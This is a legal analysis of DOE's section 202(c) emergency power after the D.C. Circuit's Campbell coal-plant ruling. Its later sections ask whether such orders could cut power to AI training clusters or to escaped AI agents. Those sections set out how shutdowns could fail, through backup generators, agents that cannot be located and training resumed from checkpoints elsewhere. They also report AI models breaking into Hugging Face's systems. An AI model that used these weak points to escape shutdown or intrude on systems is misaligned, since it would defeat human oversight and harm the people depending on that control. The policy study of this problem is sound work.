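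The challengers also argued that DOE was displacing the system set up by section 215 of the Federal Power Act, under which NERC writes binding reliability standards. Section 215 is an imperfect substitute for an emergency power, because it doesn't authorize NERC or FERC to order anyone to build a power plant. But that omission also helps the challengers, because Congress still left the amount of generation to the states when it wrote this detailed reliability law in 2005.

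In its March 2026 brief, DOE answered that Congress had defined emergencies broadly and had given the department wide discretion to decide that one exists and to choose the response. It called the challengers' proposed constraints "nonexistent limitations". It also said the region was becoming too dependent on wind and solar plants, whose output varies with the weather. The challengers replied that the closing dates were based on new oil and gas generation, even without counting new solar plants and batteries.

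The wording of section 202(c) partly supports DOE. Congress let the Secretary "determine" that an emergency exists, and one of the listed causes is a shortage of generating facilities, which usually develops over years. But the list describes what can cause an emergency, so not every such shortage is one.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the challengers, including energy law scholars and an institute at New York University's law school. The Niskanen Center filed one with the MIT economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, who argued that the order was unnecessary (Olson, Sercy and Norris, 2026, *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention*).

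Until 2024, under a doctrine known as *Chevron*, courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the judges had to decide for themselves what "emergency" means. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, raises the question of whether DOE's order would have survived under the old doctrine. The order probably would not have survived before these judges, because they based the limit on the "plain meaning" of the text, and *Chevron* did not help an agency when the law was clear.

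### How the judges defined an emergency

Judge Pillard, who wrote the opinion, used four kinds of evidence.

In the ordinary dictionary sense, an emergency is a situation that demands immediate action. A region's slowly shrinking reserves are a problem, but they aren't an emergency by themselves.

In section 202, Congress arranged federal involvement in steps, from voluntary cooperation under 202(a), to FERC orders under 202(b), which require an application and an opportunity for a hearing, to DOE's emergency power under 202(c). The D.C. Circuit concluded that Congress meant the emergency power to be "essentially the last alternative among the three".

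The limits on section 202(b) are much better evidence than the order of the subsections, which is weak evidence by itself because some subsection has to come last. If DOE could use section 202(c) for any problem that ordinary planning or a 202(b) request could solve, the government would have no reason to wait for an application or hold a hearing. The protections Congress wrote into 202(b) would have little effect.

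The Federal Power Act leaves decisions about building and closing power plants to the states. Michigan's regulators had approved the Campbell plant's closure after a year-long contested proceeding with dozens of parties. The judges objected that DOE's reading of the law would let the department choose its preferred power sources in any state and order them to run without any such process.

The judges wrote that until these orders, the federal government had used section 202(c) for short-term crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, DOE issued 21 orders under the section from 1977 to 2024 and 61 in the two years since. The second figure presumably counts each renewal separately, so it overstates the number of distinct emergencies, but the increase is still large.

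The judges' summary slightly simplifies the history. Two Virginia cases, at the Potomac River plant and later at two other coal units, each lasted more than a year and a half. However, DOE was responding to requests from a local regulator and PJM, and new transmission lines could end the need for the orders. These cases support the view that DOE should step in when local authorities can't solve a problem more than they support the view that every emergency is brief.

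### The test

Under the judges' test, a threat to the grid's reliability counts as an emergency only if it needs "an immediate response by DOE in particular". DOE therefore has to establish two things:

- **Urgency.** There is a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and someone has to act now to prevent it.
- **A need for DOE.** The state responsible for having enough generation "has not and will not timely take steps" to avert the risk.

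The judges also mentioned utilities and regional grid operators in describing when DOE can step in. If a state has no plan but the grid operator can solve the problem, DOE would struggle to show that it had to act.

A danger can count as an emergency even if it develops gradually or is years away. The judges gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that risks a serious outage in three years unless someone acts immediately. That could be an emergency today if DOE has reason to believe the state can't or won't act in time. The relevant date is the last one on which action would still work. A shortage expected next week might not qualify if the grid operator already has enough replacement power.

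This makes the ruling less restrictive than the challengers' reading. Environmental groups, filing as Public Interest Organizations, had told DOE in a request to reconsider a later Campbell order that section 202(c) covers only "imminent, unexpected shortfalls". The shortfall in the judges' nuclear plant example is neither imminent nor unexpected. DOE's 1981 rules define an emergency as an "unexpected" lack of supply, so to use the power in such a case, DOE might have to rely on the rules' separate language about poor planning or revise the rules.

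The test is harder to apply when a shortage crosses state lines. MISO covers parts of 15 states, and a plant in one can supply power to another. If Michigan had enough power for itself but Illinois did not, DOE could argue that Michigan's plan would not solve the regional shortage. That is probably the best argument for a broader federal power, because no single state is responsible for the whole region. It didn't fit the Campbell case well, because Illinois and Minnesota were suing to end the order and the Organization of MISO States had asked DOE to reconsider it.

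### Why the Campbell order failed

DOE's original reason was the "potential for electricity supply shortfalls" in summer 2025. It cited NERC's summer assessment and a MISO presentation on its capacity auction results. But NERC had found that MISO had "adequate anticipated resources" for a normal summer peak, and DOE acknowledged that MISO had bought enough capacity.

That finding is compatible with NERC's warning of elevated risk, since a region can have enough power for an ordinary peak and still run short in an extreme one. DOE erred by relying on the warning alone. The judges wrote that it had given no specifics about the "potential severity, timing, location, or likelihood" of a shortage. It also hadn't shown why MISO, Michigan and FERC couldn't handle a shortage with the tools they had.

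MISO issued an Energy Emergency Alert on June 23, 2025, a month after the order. The alert doesn't justify that order, because courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons and evidence it gave at the time. DOE can cite the alert to defend later orders, but it would still need to explain why MISO couldn't manage without federal help.

The judges gave even less weight to the five-year forecast. A shortage expected in 2030 is a reason to build power plants and lines, and states and grid operators routinely plan for such shortages. The forecast could have satisfied the test only if DOE had identified something that had to happen in 2025 and shown that Michigan would fail to do it. DOE's argument that a closed coal plant is hard to reopen matters only if the region will need this particular plant, and Consumers had already arranged replacements that Michigan and MISO had found sufficient.

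The judges also considered the effect on the electricity market, warning that DOE's approach "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). In a capacity market, investors take high prices as a sign that the region needs new plants. The judges reasoned that if the government keeps old plants running outside that market, prices may be too low to attract replacements.

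This is plausible, though the effect of Campbell alone is uncertain. DOE doesn't let the plant count as capacity, so it shouldn't lower auction prices directly. But it sells electricity, which takes some revenue from competing plants. The larger effect may be on companies deciding whether to build a gas plant, since they have to consider that DOE could keep several old coal plants open to compete with it.

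The judges vacated (canceled) the order because they found that DOE lacked the authority to issue it. They saw no point in sending it back for a better explanation. Canceling it wouldn't disrupt anything, since it had expired more than a year earlier.

### Questions the court did not decide

The judges didn't rule on the challengers' other objections. One, described in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant*, was that DOE had ignored further limits on its power that apply even in a real emergency. Section 202(c) orders have to "best meet the emergency", so a future challenger could accept that there is a shortage and argue that an old coal plant is a poor way to relieve it.

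The court also didn't rule on what the war clause lets DOE do, because DOE had relied on a peacetime emergency. The judges did refer in passing to war and "other 'emergency' situations", which suggests that they saw war as one kind of emergency. A challenger could cite that phrase against a wartime order that had nothing to do with the electricity supply. But the phrase wasn't needed to decide the case, so later judges don't have to follow it.

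The judges also did not set the outer limits of what DOE can order in an emergency. They described the power as one to compel generation, connect facilities and provide electricity. Like the statute, that description doesn't mention disconnecting a customer. However, Campbell was about making a plant run, so the judges didn't need to decide whether DOE can make a customer stop using power.

Much of the next dispute may be about facts. The judges decided independently what "emergency" means, but the Federal Power Act makes an agency's factual findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them. If DOE produces an engineering study estimating when and where a shortage is likely and how many megawatts it would involve, a court will probably give the study more weight than it gave DOE's legal argument. It is less clear how much evidence DOE needs to predict that a state will fail to act,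 particularly when the state has a plan that looks adequate.

### DOE asks the full court to reconsider

DOE petitioned on October 26 for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. That was the last day of the 45-day period that federal appeal rules allow when the government is a party. The department argued that the panel was wrong to require it to defer to what states do, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

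West Virginia and 12 other states filed a brief in support on November 3. They told the court that the ruling had improperly limited DOE's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* (Lotshaw, 2026). The ruling protects state authority, but a state that depends on imported power, or fears that its neighbors are closing plants too fast, may still want DOE to have strong emergency powers.

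*Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing* (Mehta, 2026) reports that by November 18 Michigan and the environmental groups had answered that DOE misinterpreted the ruling. They seem to be right about deference, because the panel didn't require DOE to accept whatever a state decides. DOE can still overrule a state if it shows that the state is unable or unwilling to prevent a serious shortage. DOE's concern is more persuasive as a practical one, since proving that a state will fail takes time, which may be scarce in a crisis that develops over weeks.

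As of December 1, 2026, there was no known ruling on the petition. Full rehearings are rare and require the votes of a majority of the court's active judges, and the panel was unanimous. DOE can also ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Benesch gives the deadline as December 10, 90 days after the ruling, but a timely rehearing petition resets it, so DOE will have 90 days from the date of the denial if the D.C. Circuit denies rehearing.

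### Why the orders continued

On the day of the ruling, Campbell was running under DOE's sixth order, which was due to expire on November 14. Consumers Energy said it would keep complying while it reviewed the decision, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid*. DOE issued a seventh order in mid-November.

The judges canceled only the May 2025 order and did not forbid DOE to issue another. A federal appeals court's judgment also takes formal effect only when the court issues its mandate, which it normally does after dealing with any timely rehearing petition. The headline of CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* is therefore too strong as a statement of law. Each new order binds MISO and Consumers until it expires or someone with authority suspends or cancels it.

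But DOE has not explained how the new order would pass the court's test. As The Vanguard USA noted, DOE did not mention the ruling in its announcement. DOE did cite a federal study of the previous winter's cold, which is more specific than the general warning behind the first order. The study could help show that MISO might run short this winter, but not that Michigan and MISO would fail to prepare.

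The judges objected that DOE had not identified an emergency, and the tighter limits on economic dispatch in DOE's recent orders don't address that objection either.

The short duration of each order has also helped DOE. The first expired on August 21, 2025, according to *DOE Order No. 202-26-39*, and the judges ruled on it 386 days later. By then DOE had replaced it five times. If every challenge takes that long, DOE can lose each case and still keep the plant open under a newer order that no court has reviewed.

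Challengers can try to break this cycle by asking for a stay, which suspends an order while the case continues. Michigan Attorney General Nessel asked DOE to stay the fifth Campbell order, arguing that the state and its people would otherwise suffer irreparable injury. A court would probably take such a request more seriously now that the D.C. Circuit has defined the legal test. Challengers could also ask the court to decide the remaining cases quickly, without full briefing and argument.

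### The other plants and cases

By December 1, DOE had issued 33 orders for the seven plants, counting renewals, and the court had canceled one. Petitions against later Campbell orders were still pending when the court ruled. The court had also put the other challenges to DOE's coal plant orders on hold until it resolved the Michigan case, so they will probably stay on hold until it acts on DOE's rehearing petition.

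Companies subject to the first Craig order filed their own petition in April 2026. Their position differs from that of Consumers, which asked only to recover its costs. A court may find it harder to dismiss opposition to an order as a disagreement about climate policy when the companies that have to run the plant are the ones objecting.

The ruling doesn't automatically cancel any of these orders, but later D.C. Circuit panels generally have to follow it. The Federal Power Act also lets challengers bring their cases in that court even when the plant is in a state covered by a different appeals court, so DOE can't avoid the precedent by issuing orders for plants elsewhere.

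Some orders are more vulnerable than others. For Stanton in Florida, DOE relied partly on long-term projections about supplying new data centers, even though NERC had rated the state at normal risk. Those projections resemble the five-year forecast the judges rejected. DOE has a somewhat better argument for Eddystone, because PJM publicly supported the order and had warned that plants were closing too quickly. But PJM had also approved Eddystone's closure, and neither PJM nor Pennsylvania is known to have told DOE that it had no other way to avoid a shortage.

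Orders for a storm or heat wave are much safer from legal challenge. They usually last days, and normally a grid operator has asked for them because it expects to run out of reserves. A request from PJM or ERCOT is good evidence that the region can't solve the problem alone. The 2026 orders on backup generators fit this pattern, so they probably satisfy the new definition of an emergency. They are more vulnerable on whether DOE can give orders to customers who own generators, which the Michigan case did not raise.

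The judges also did not decide who pays when a court cancels an order that a company has already obeyed. Congress preserved the protection from environmental liability in that situation but did not mention costs. Consumers Energy will probably argue that it had no choice but to comply, and it would be harsh to leave the company with the bill. Customers can answer that they shouldn't have to pay for an unlawful order. The dispute over Campbell's costs is before FERC. Benesch reports that on October 1 FERC rejected a plan for recovering the costs of the Centralia plant in Washington state.

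### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these disputes by rewriting section 202(c). Members have introduced two bills to amend it in the current Congress, S. 4337 in the Senate and H.R. 7977 in the House. Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

H.R. 7977 would extend the 90-day limit to every section 202(c) order, including orders that raise no conflict with environmental law, such as some that only connect two power systems. The bill would make little difference to the Campbell plant if DOE could still renew its orders, because each of the plant's seven orders has lasted 90 days or less and DOE has issued another each time. To prevent repeated renewals, Congress would have to limit them or write its own definition of an emergency.

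## Whether an order could cut power to an AI training cluster

Section 202(c) probably does not give DOE the authority to cut power to a training cluster on the basis of what its chips are computing. During a real shortage, DOE could do more and might be able to send a cluster's electricity to other customers. But many sites could keep computing on their own generators, and a developer could resume training from a checkpoint wherever it had enough chips.

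No court has ruled on using section 202(c) to stop AI training, and no official is known to have proposed it. This analysis is therefore inferred from the wording of the law, past orders and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling. It is broadly consistent with *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026). The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control.

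### Whether "delivery" includes refusing delivery

The Secretary of Energy can "require by order" certain generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity. To disconnect a cluster, DOE would have to argue that the power to require delivery includes the power to forbid it.

If a region is 800 MW short, an order to keep homes and hospitals supplied means that other customers have to use 800 MW less. Congress apparently accepted that an emergency order could leave some customers with less electricity, since it protected a utility's own customers from forced sales under section 202(b) but not under section 202(c), which covers emergencies.

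DOE has also ordered at least one thing that isn't on the list. In May 2025 it told Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around certain transmission lines, which helps keep the lines working but is not itself transmission. The Congressional Research Service found no other order of that kind since 2000, but this one fits its view that DOE can require almost any temporary change in how the system operates.

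DOE could make a weaker argument from the 2015 amendment, which protects companies from environmental liability for any "omission or action" necessary to comply with an order. The word "omission" might imply that DOE can order a company not to do something, but here it means an omission that breaks an environmental rule, such as not running pollution controls.

The rest of the wording favors the cluster's owner. In the same amendment, Congress described an order as one that "requires generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", with no mention of stopping any of them. The payment clause covers companies that can't agree on an "arrangement between them", which fits a sale of power much better than a disconnection. DOE's rules, in the eCFR, describe a power to order connections, generation or delivery. They mention disconnection only for temporary facilities built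 for an emergency, which companies must normally disconnect within 30 days after the emergency ends.

State authority over retail service also weighs against DOE. Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, says it is untested how far federal authority over data centers extends, even for new legislation. If a law written for data centers might face a legal fight, DOE would have difficulty finding the same authority in a sentence from 1935 that doesn't mention customers.

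The most convincing reading lies between the two positions. DOE can probably order delivery to particular recipients, even if other customers lose power as a result, but it probably can't order a disconnection that doesn't supply anyone else. If a utility cut off a 1 GW cluster on a mild night with plenty of power available, power plants would produce 1 GW less and no other customer would be better off. Such an order would not seem to "require" the delivery of anything.

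### Who DOE could order

Grid operators and investor-owned utilities are the easiest to reach with an order. The Department of Energy (DOE) noted in its May 2026 order to PJM that every load is under the "responsibility and control" of exactly one Balancing Authority. DOE could therefore quickly identify the operator responsible for a cluster's grid supply, and the operator could tell the utility to disconnect the cluster.

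City-owned utilities and other public power bodies are a harder case. DOE's rules include them, and the caption of Public Interest Organizations' *Exhibit to Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* shows that DOE addressed its Stanton order to the city-owned Orlando Utilities Commission. Klass and Owen also cite a June 1941 order to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which now supplies xAI's Memphis site through the city's utility.

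The Federal Power Act exempts government-owned utilities from most of its provisions. Congress has listed the exceptions, adding section 215A, the grid security power, in 2015, but the list doesn't include section 202(c). A city that didn't want to disconnect a large customer could argue that DOE has no authority over its utility, though it would have to explain why DOE and its predecessor have given such orders since 1941.

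DOE can give ERCOT orders even though ERCOT is exempt from most FERC regulation. FOX 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026) describes one that DOE issued in January.

Of the parties connected to the grid, a data center owner is the most doubtful recipient of a DOE order. A company with backup generators or its own high-voltage substation might qualify as an "entity" under DOE's rules, while one that only buys electricity would not. Even if a company qualifies, DOE's authority concerns how it runs its electrical supply equipment, which does not include chips. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that the October 2026 order to PJM was still about moving large customers to backup power.

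A utility cannot cut power to a site that has no grid connection. DOE would have to order the owner to stop its turbines, and DOE is not known to have given any generator such an order.

DOE would have a better argument for ordering an on-site power plant to send its electricity to the grid, which is probably the closest section 202(c) comes to a power to stop a cluster. Such an order would require generation and delivery, as the Federal Power Commission required of Carolina Aluminum's dams in 1941. If a site's turbines produced 250 MW and the region was short of power, DOE could direct all 250 MW to other customers, and the chips would lose that supply.

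An order to send a data center's on-site power to the grid would be practical only if the region needed the electricity and the site had lines and protective equipment that could carry it out. DOE could order a "temporary connection" for a site with no grid connection, but building one for hundreds of megawatts could take months.

### How an order would work in practice

DOE can issue a familiar kind of order within a day, as it did for ERCOT and PJM in 2026. A new kind would take longer, because DOE's lawyers would have to explain how it fits the law and the utility's lawyers would want to check their reasoning. DOE's rules let a governor, a state energy agency or a state utility commission request an order, so a state official with no power to disconnect a cluster could ask DOE to try.

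**Penalties.** Klass and Owen note that FERC can fine companies that violate the Federal Power Act. In 2005 Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million a day per violation, and it has since risen with inflation. A utility would take that seriously, but an AI company might decide to pay. If a 1 GW cluster cost $40 billion and lasted five years, each day of use would be worth about $22 million. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, and the company would find a court order harder to treat as a business expense.

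A company has 30 days to ask DOE to reconsider an order. If DOE doesn't act within 30 days of the request, the company can treat it as denied and go to court. Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order.

The second Campbell order shows how slow reconsideration can be. The Department of Energy issued the order on August 20, 2025, and received requests to reconsider it on September 8 and 11. The department published its answer on January 21, 2026, about two months after the order expired.

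To get a stay like the one Nessel requested for Campbell, a challenger normally has to show harm that money can't repair later. A court can put a price on lost computing time, which would count against an AI company. But if the company couldn't sue anyone for the money, a judge might well treat the loss as irreparable.

**Liability.** Because the 2015 protection doesn't cover breach of contract, a utility that disconnected a cluster would have to rely on any clause about government orders in its tariff. If a court later ruled that DOE lacked the necessary authority, the developer would argue that the clause never applied. A cautious utility might therefore ask for a court order before disconnecting the cluster.

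**Compensation.** Section 202(c) lets the government set payments "to or by" the parties affected by an order. In a shortage, the customers who received the cluster's electricity could pay for it. If nobody received it, the government would be the only obvious payer.

The developer could then claim that the government had taken its property and owed compensation under the Constitution. The Supreme Court reached different results in two such claims from the First World War. In 1923, it awarded nothing to Omnia, which lost its steel supply when the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output. In 1931, it ruled that the government owed International Paper compensation for taking over the power output at Niagara Falls and shutting off the water that ran the company's mill. International Paper owned a right to the water, while Omnia only had a contract to buy steel. A data center with a contract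 to buy electricity looks more like Omnia, unless the government took electricity from the data center's own power plant.

### Five cases

The best legal basis for a cut depends on why officials want it.

| Case | Power that fits best | Would computing stop? |
|---|---|---|
| A real shortage of electricity | Load shedding by the grid operator | At sites without enough backup power, usually for hours |
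| A cluster's power swings threaten the grid | The utility's right to disconnect disturbing equipment | Perhaps, because the swings would also strain the site's own generators |
| AI agents attack the grid | Section 215A | Only if officials find the sites running the agents and backup power fails |
| A dangerous training run that doesn't affect the grid | No electricity law | No lawful order would stop it |
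| The same run during a war | The Defense Production Act | Perhaps, if the government also limits the site's fuel |

Suppose a heat wave leaves PJM 2,000 MW short while a 1 GW training cluster is still drawing power from the grid. Section 202(c) clearly applies if PJM asks for help and neither it nor the states can fill the gap. DOE could let PJM move the cluster onto the cluster's own generators. PJM could then cut off firm customers under its existing procedures, including the cluster if it was still on the grid.

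An order would be weakest if it singled out one AI company. Utilities must treat their customers without undue prejudice, so they would need a grid-related reason to cut one off, such as the cluster's size, its location behind a congested line or its contract. A site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, where the AI chips have no backup supply, would stop training at once, while others could continue on diesel or gas. Once PJM had enough power again, there would be no reason to keep any of them off the grid.

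Sudden swings in a cluster's power use can endanger the grid even when there is no electricity shortage. In E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks*, NERC warns that a large data center's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments when a phase of training ends, then rise again as suddenly. Swings of that size can make protective equipment shut down lines and power plants, which could set off further shutdowns. Data center operators usually don't warn grid operators before a swing.

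The utility has the clearest authority here because tariffs commonly let it disconnect equipment that disturbs other customers' supply. DOE would struggle to show that it had to step in when the utility could disconnect the site itself. The owner's best defense would be to fix the problem, for example by installing batteries or changing the software so that the chips don't all pause together. After that, the utility would have to reconnect the site.

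Disconnection might interrupt training even at a site with plenty of generators. A swing of 300 MW is about 0.3 percent of PJM's demand on a mild day, but 30 percent of the supply at a 1 GW site running on its own power. The developer would probably have to slow the run or smooth its demand to keep the generators from tripping.

If AI agents broke into a grid operator's control system and the President declared a grid security emergency under section 215A, the Secretary could order the utility to disconnect the data center running them, as long as that would help stop the attack. Section 202(c) would help with any resulting shortage but is poorly suited to stopping the attacker.

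The weakest point of cutting power is the need to find the right building. Agents may run on rented chips in several places, and a finished model doesn't need the cluster that trained it. Colgan and colleagues list failure to physically locate the agent among five ways a shutdown could fail. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point made the same objection to kill switches in general: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

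Even if officials identified the right building, cutting its grid power could leave the agents running on backup generators. Cutting its internet connection would probably stop the attack sooner, because the agents need a network to reach the grid's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Section 215A would not have applied, because that incident didn't threaten the grid.

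**A dangerous training run that doesn't affect the grid.** Suppose officials conclude that a model would be able to cause mass deaths after another month of training. The cluster draws steady power in a region that has enough electricity. The electricity supply is not at risk, so there is no emergency under the D.C. Circuit's test. Section 215A and the 1978 gas laws don't apply either.

Officials might look for a reason related to the grid. They would easily find support for one, since DOE has already cited NERC's warnings and the growth of data centers in several regions. DOE could declare a shortage and order the utility to supply other customers first.

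An order to shut down one AI cluster day and night in a region with ordinary power reserves would probably fail in court. At the Michigan hearing, the government's own lawyer said that an order needs "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order", according to Inside Climate News. DOE would have to explain why this cluster had to close when similar ones nearby could stay open, and why it had to stay off at night when demand was low. In its rules, DOE suggests treating a utility as short of energy when it expects to fall 10 percent short of its normal daily needs or can't meet its normal peak demand. A region with ordinary reserves would be far from either threshold.

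A judge could also look at DOE's real motive. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Speeches and emails about the danger of the model could lead a judge to reject DOE's explanation for the same reason. But the Court accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one, so DOE's position would be much stronger if the region really were short of power.

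One reply is that the order could cut power to the cluster before any court ruled on it. The first Campbell order had expired more than a year before the court struck it down. Officials who believed a catastrophe was weeks away might accept losing a lawsuit the following year.

But a court would probably move faster here than it did in Campbell. An AI company that lost a gigawatt of computing would ask for emergency relief the same day, and a judge can suspend an order within days or hours. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, a federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did so on June 2.

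A few days without grid power might also accomplish little if the site had generators or the developer had another cluster. The delay would help only if officials used it for something else, such as persuading the company to stop or getting a court order against it. Inventing a shortage would also give grid operators and judges more reason to doubt DOE's next emergency order, which might be about a real blackout.

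The federal government has already used an export control order to force a company to switch off AI models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes the order, which told Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users, so it disabled access for everyone. That order concerned the use of finished models. A similar order for a model in training might keep foreign staff from working on it, but a developer with enough American staff could continue training.

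If the same training run took place during a war, the Secretary could use section 202(c) without first determining that a shortage or other emergency exists. The war would not change what the Secretary can order. DOE would still be requiring delivery of electricity, and in a region with plenty of power there would still be nobody to receive the cluster's electricity. The company could also dispute whether a limited military operation counts as a "war".

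DOE would have a much stronger case if the war had caused an electricity shortage. An order could then send a cluster's electricity to a munitions plant, much as the Federal Power Commission directed power to a war manufacturer in 1941. The cluster would lose power because the plant needed it, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess that choice in wartime.

Without a shortage, officials would do better to use a defense law, as the War Production Board did at Niagara Falls in 1942. The closest modern equivalent is the Defense Production Act, which Trump cited in his April 2026 memorandum on coal. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense, but these powers expire unless Congress renews them. Presidents have delegated the authority over "all forms of energy" to the Secretary of Energy.

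The weak point of that approach is that the government would have to show that stopping the training run promotes national defense, after years of describing AI as essential to it. A finding that the model could help an enemy or endanger the military might be enough. A company could cite Truman's steel case, which arose during the Korean War, to argue that a president can't go beyond what Congress has authorized, even in wartime.

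The government could also use the Defense Production Act to allocate diesel and natural gas to other users. A site that had lost grid power might then run out of fuel for its backup generators within a day or two. Section 202(c) doesn't let DOE ration a customer's fuel.

### Proposals for stopping AI systems

Colgan and colleagues call cutting electricity, a commonly suggested last resort, "at best a weak backstop". They think officials would most want to cut power to a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. They consider a court order the realistic route if the company won't stop the system voluntarily. They also point to the difficulty of finding the agent and to on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Finally, they note uncertainty about the law and about which institution would act.

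Their main scenario is an AI system that has already escaped. A training run is easier to find, because a building that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide. But the legal problem is at least as difficult, because officials would be acting on predicted harm rather than harm the model was already causing.

Most recent proposals target the developer rather than its electricity supply. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to restrict, slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

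An order to a developer avoids the problem of backup generators because the company's staff can stop the software themselves. It wouldn't help if the company refused or had lost control of the system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. He also expected companies to do no more than the law required. His doubt about speed applies even more strongly to a power cut, which also requires a utility's help.

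The bill had stalled by September. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, on September 16, and that a bill of the same name reached the House eight days later. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think lawmakers have focused too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision.

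Officials have been vague about electricity. In a remark quoted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), President Trump said that "we always have something to stop them", without identifying any legal power. In September, the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

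California may be better placed than DOE to write a rule about disconnecting data centers, because states control retail electric service. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom told a panel of experts on September 18 to study a kill switch for advanced AI. The state could require utilities to disconnect a site on a court's order, protect them from claims for breach of contract, and apply the same order to the site's own generators. These rules would cover only sites in California, and a developer could continue the training run from a checkpoint in another state.
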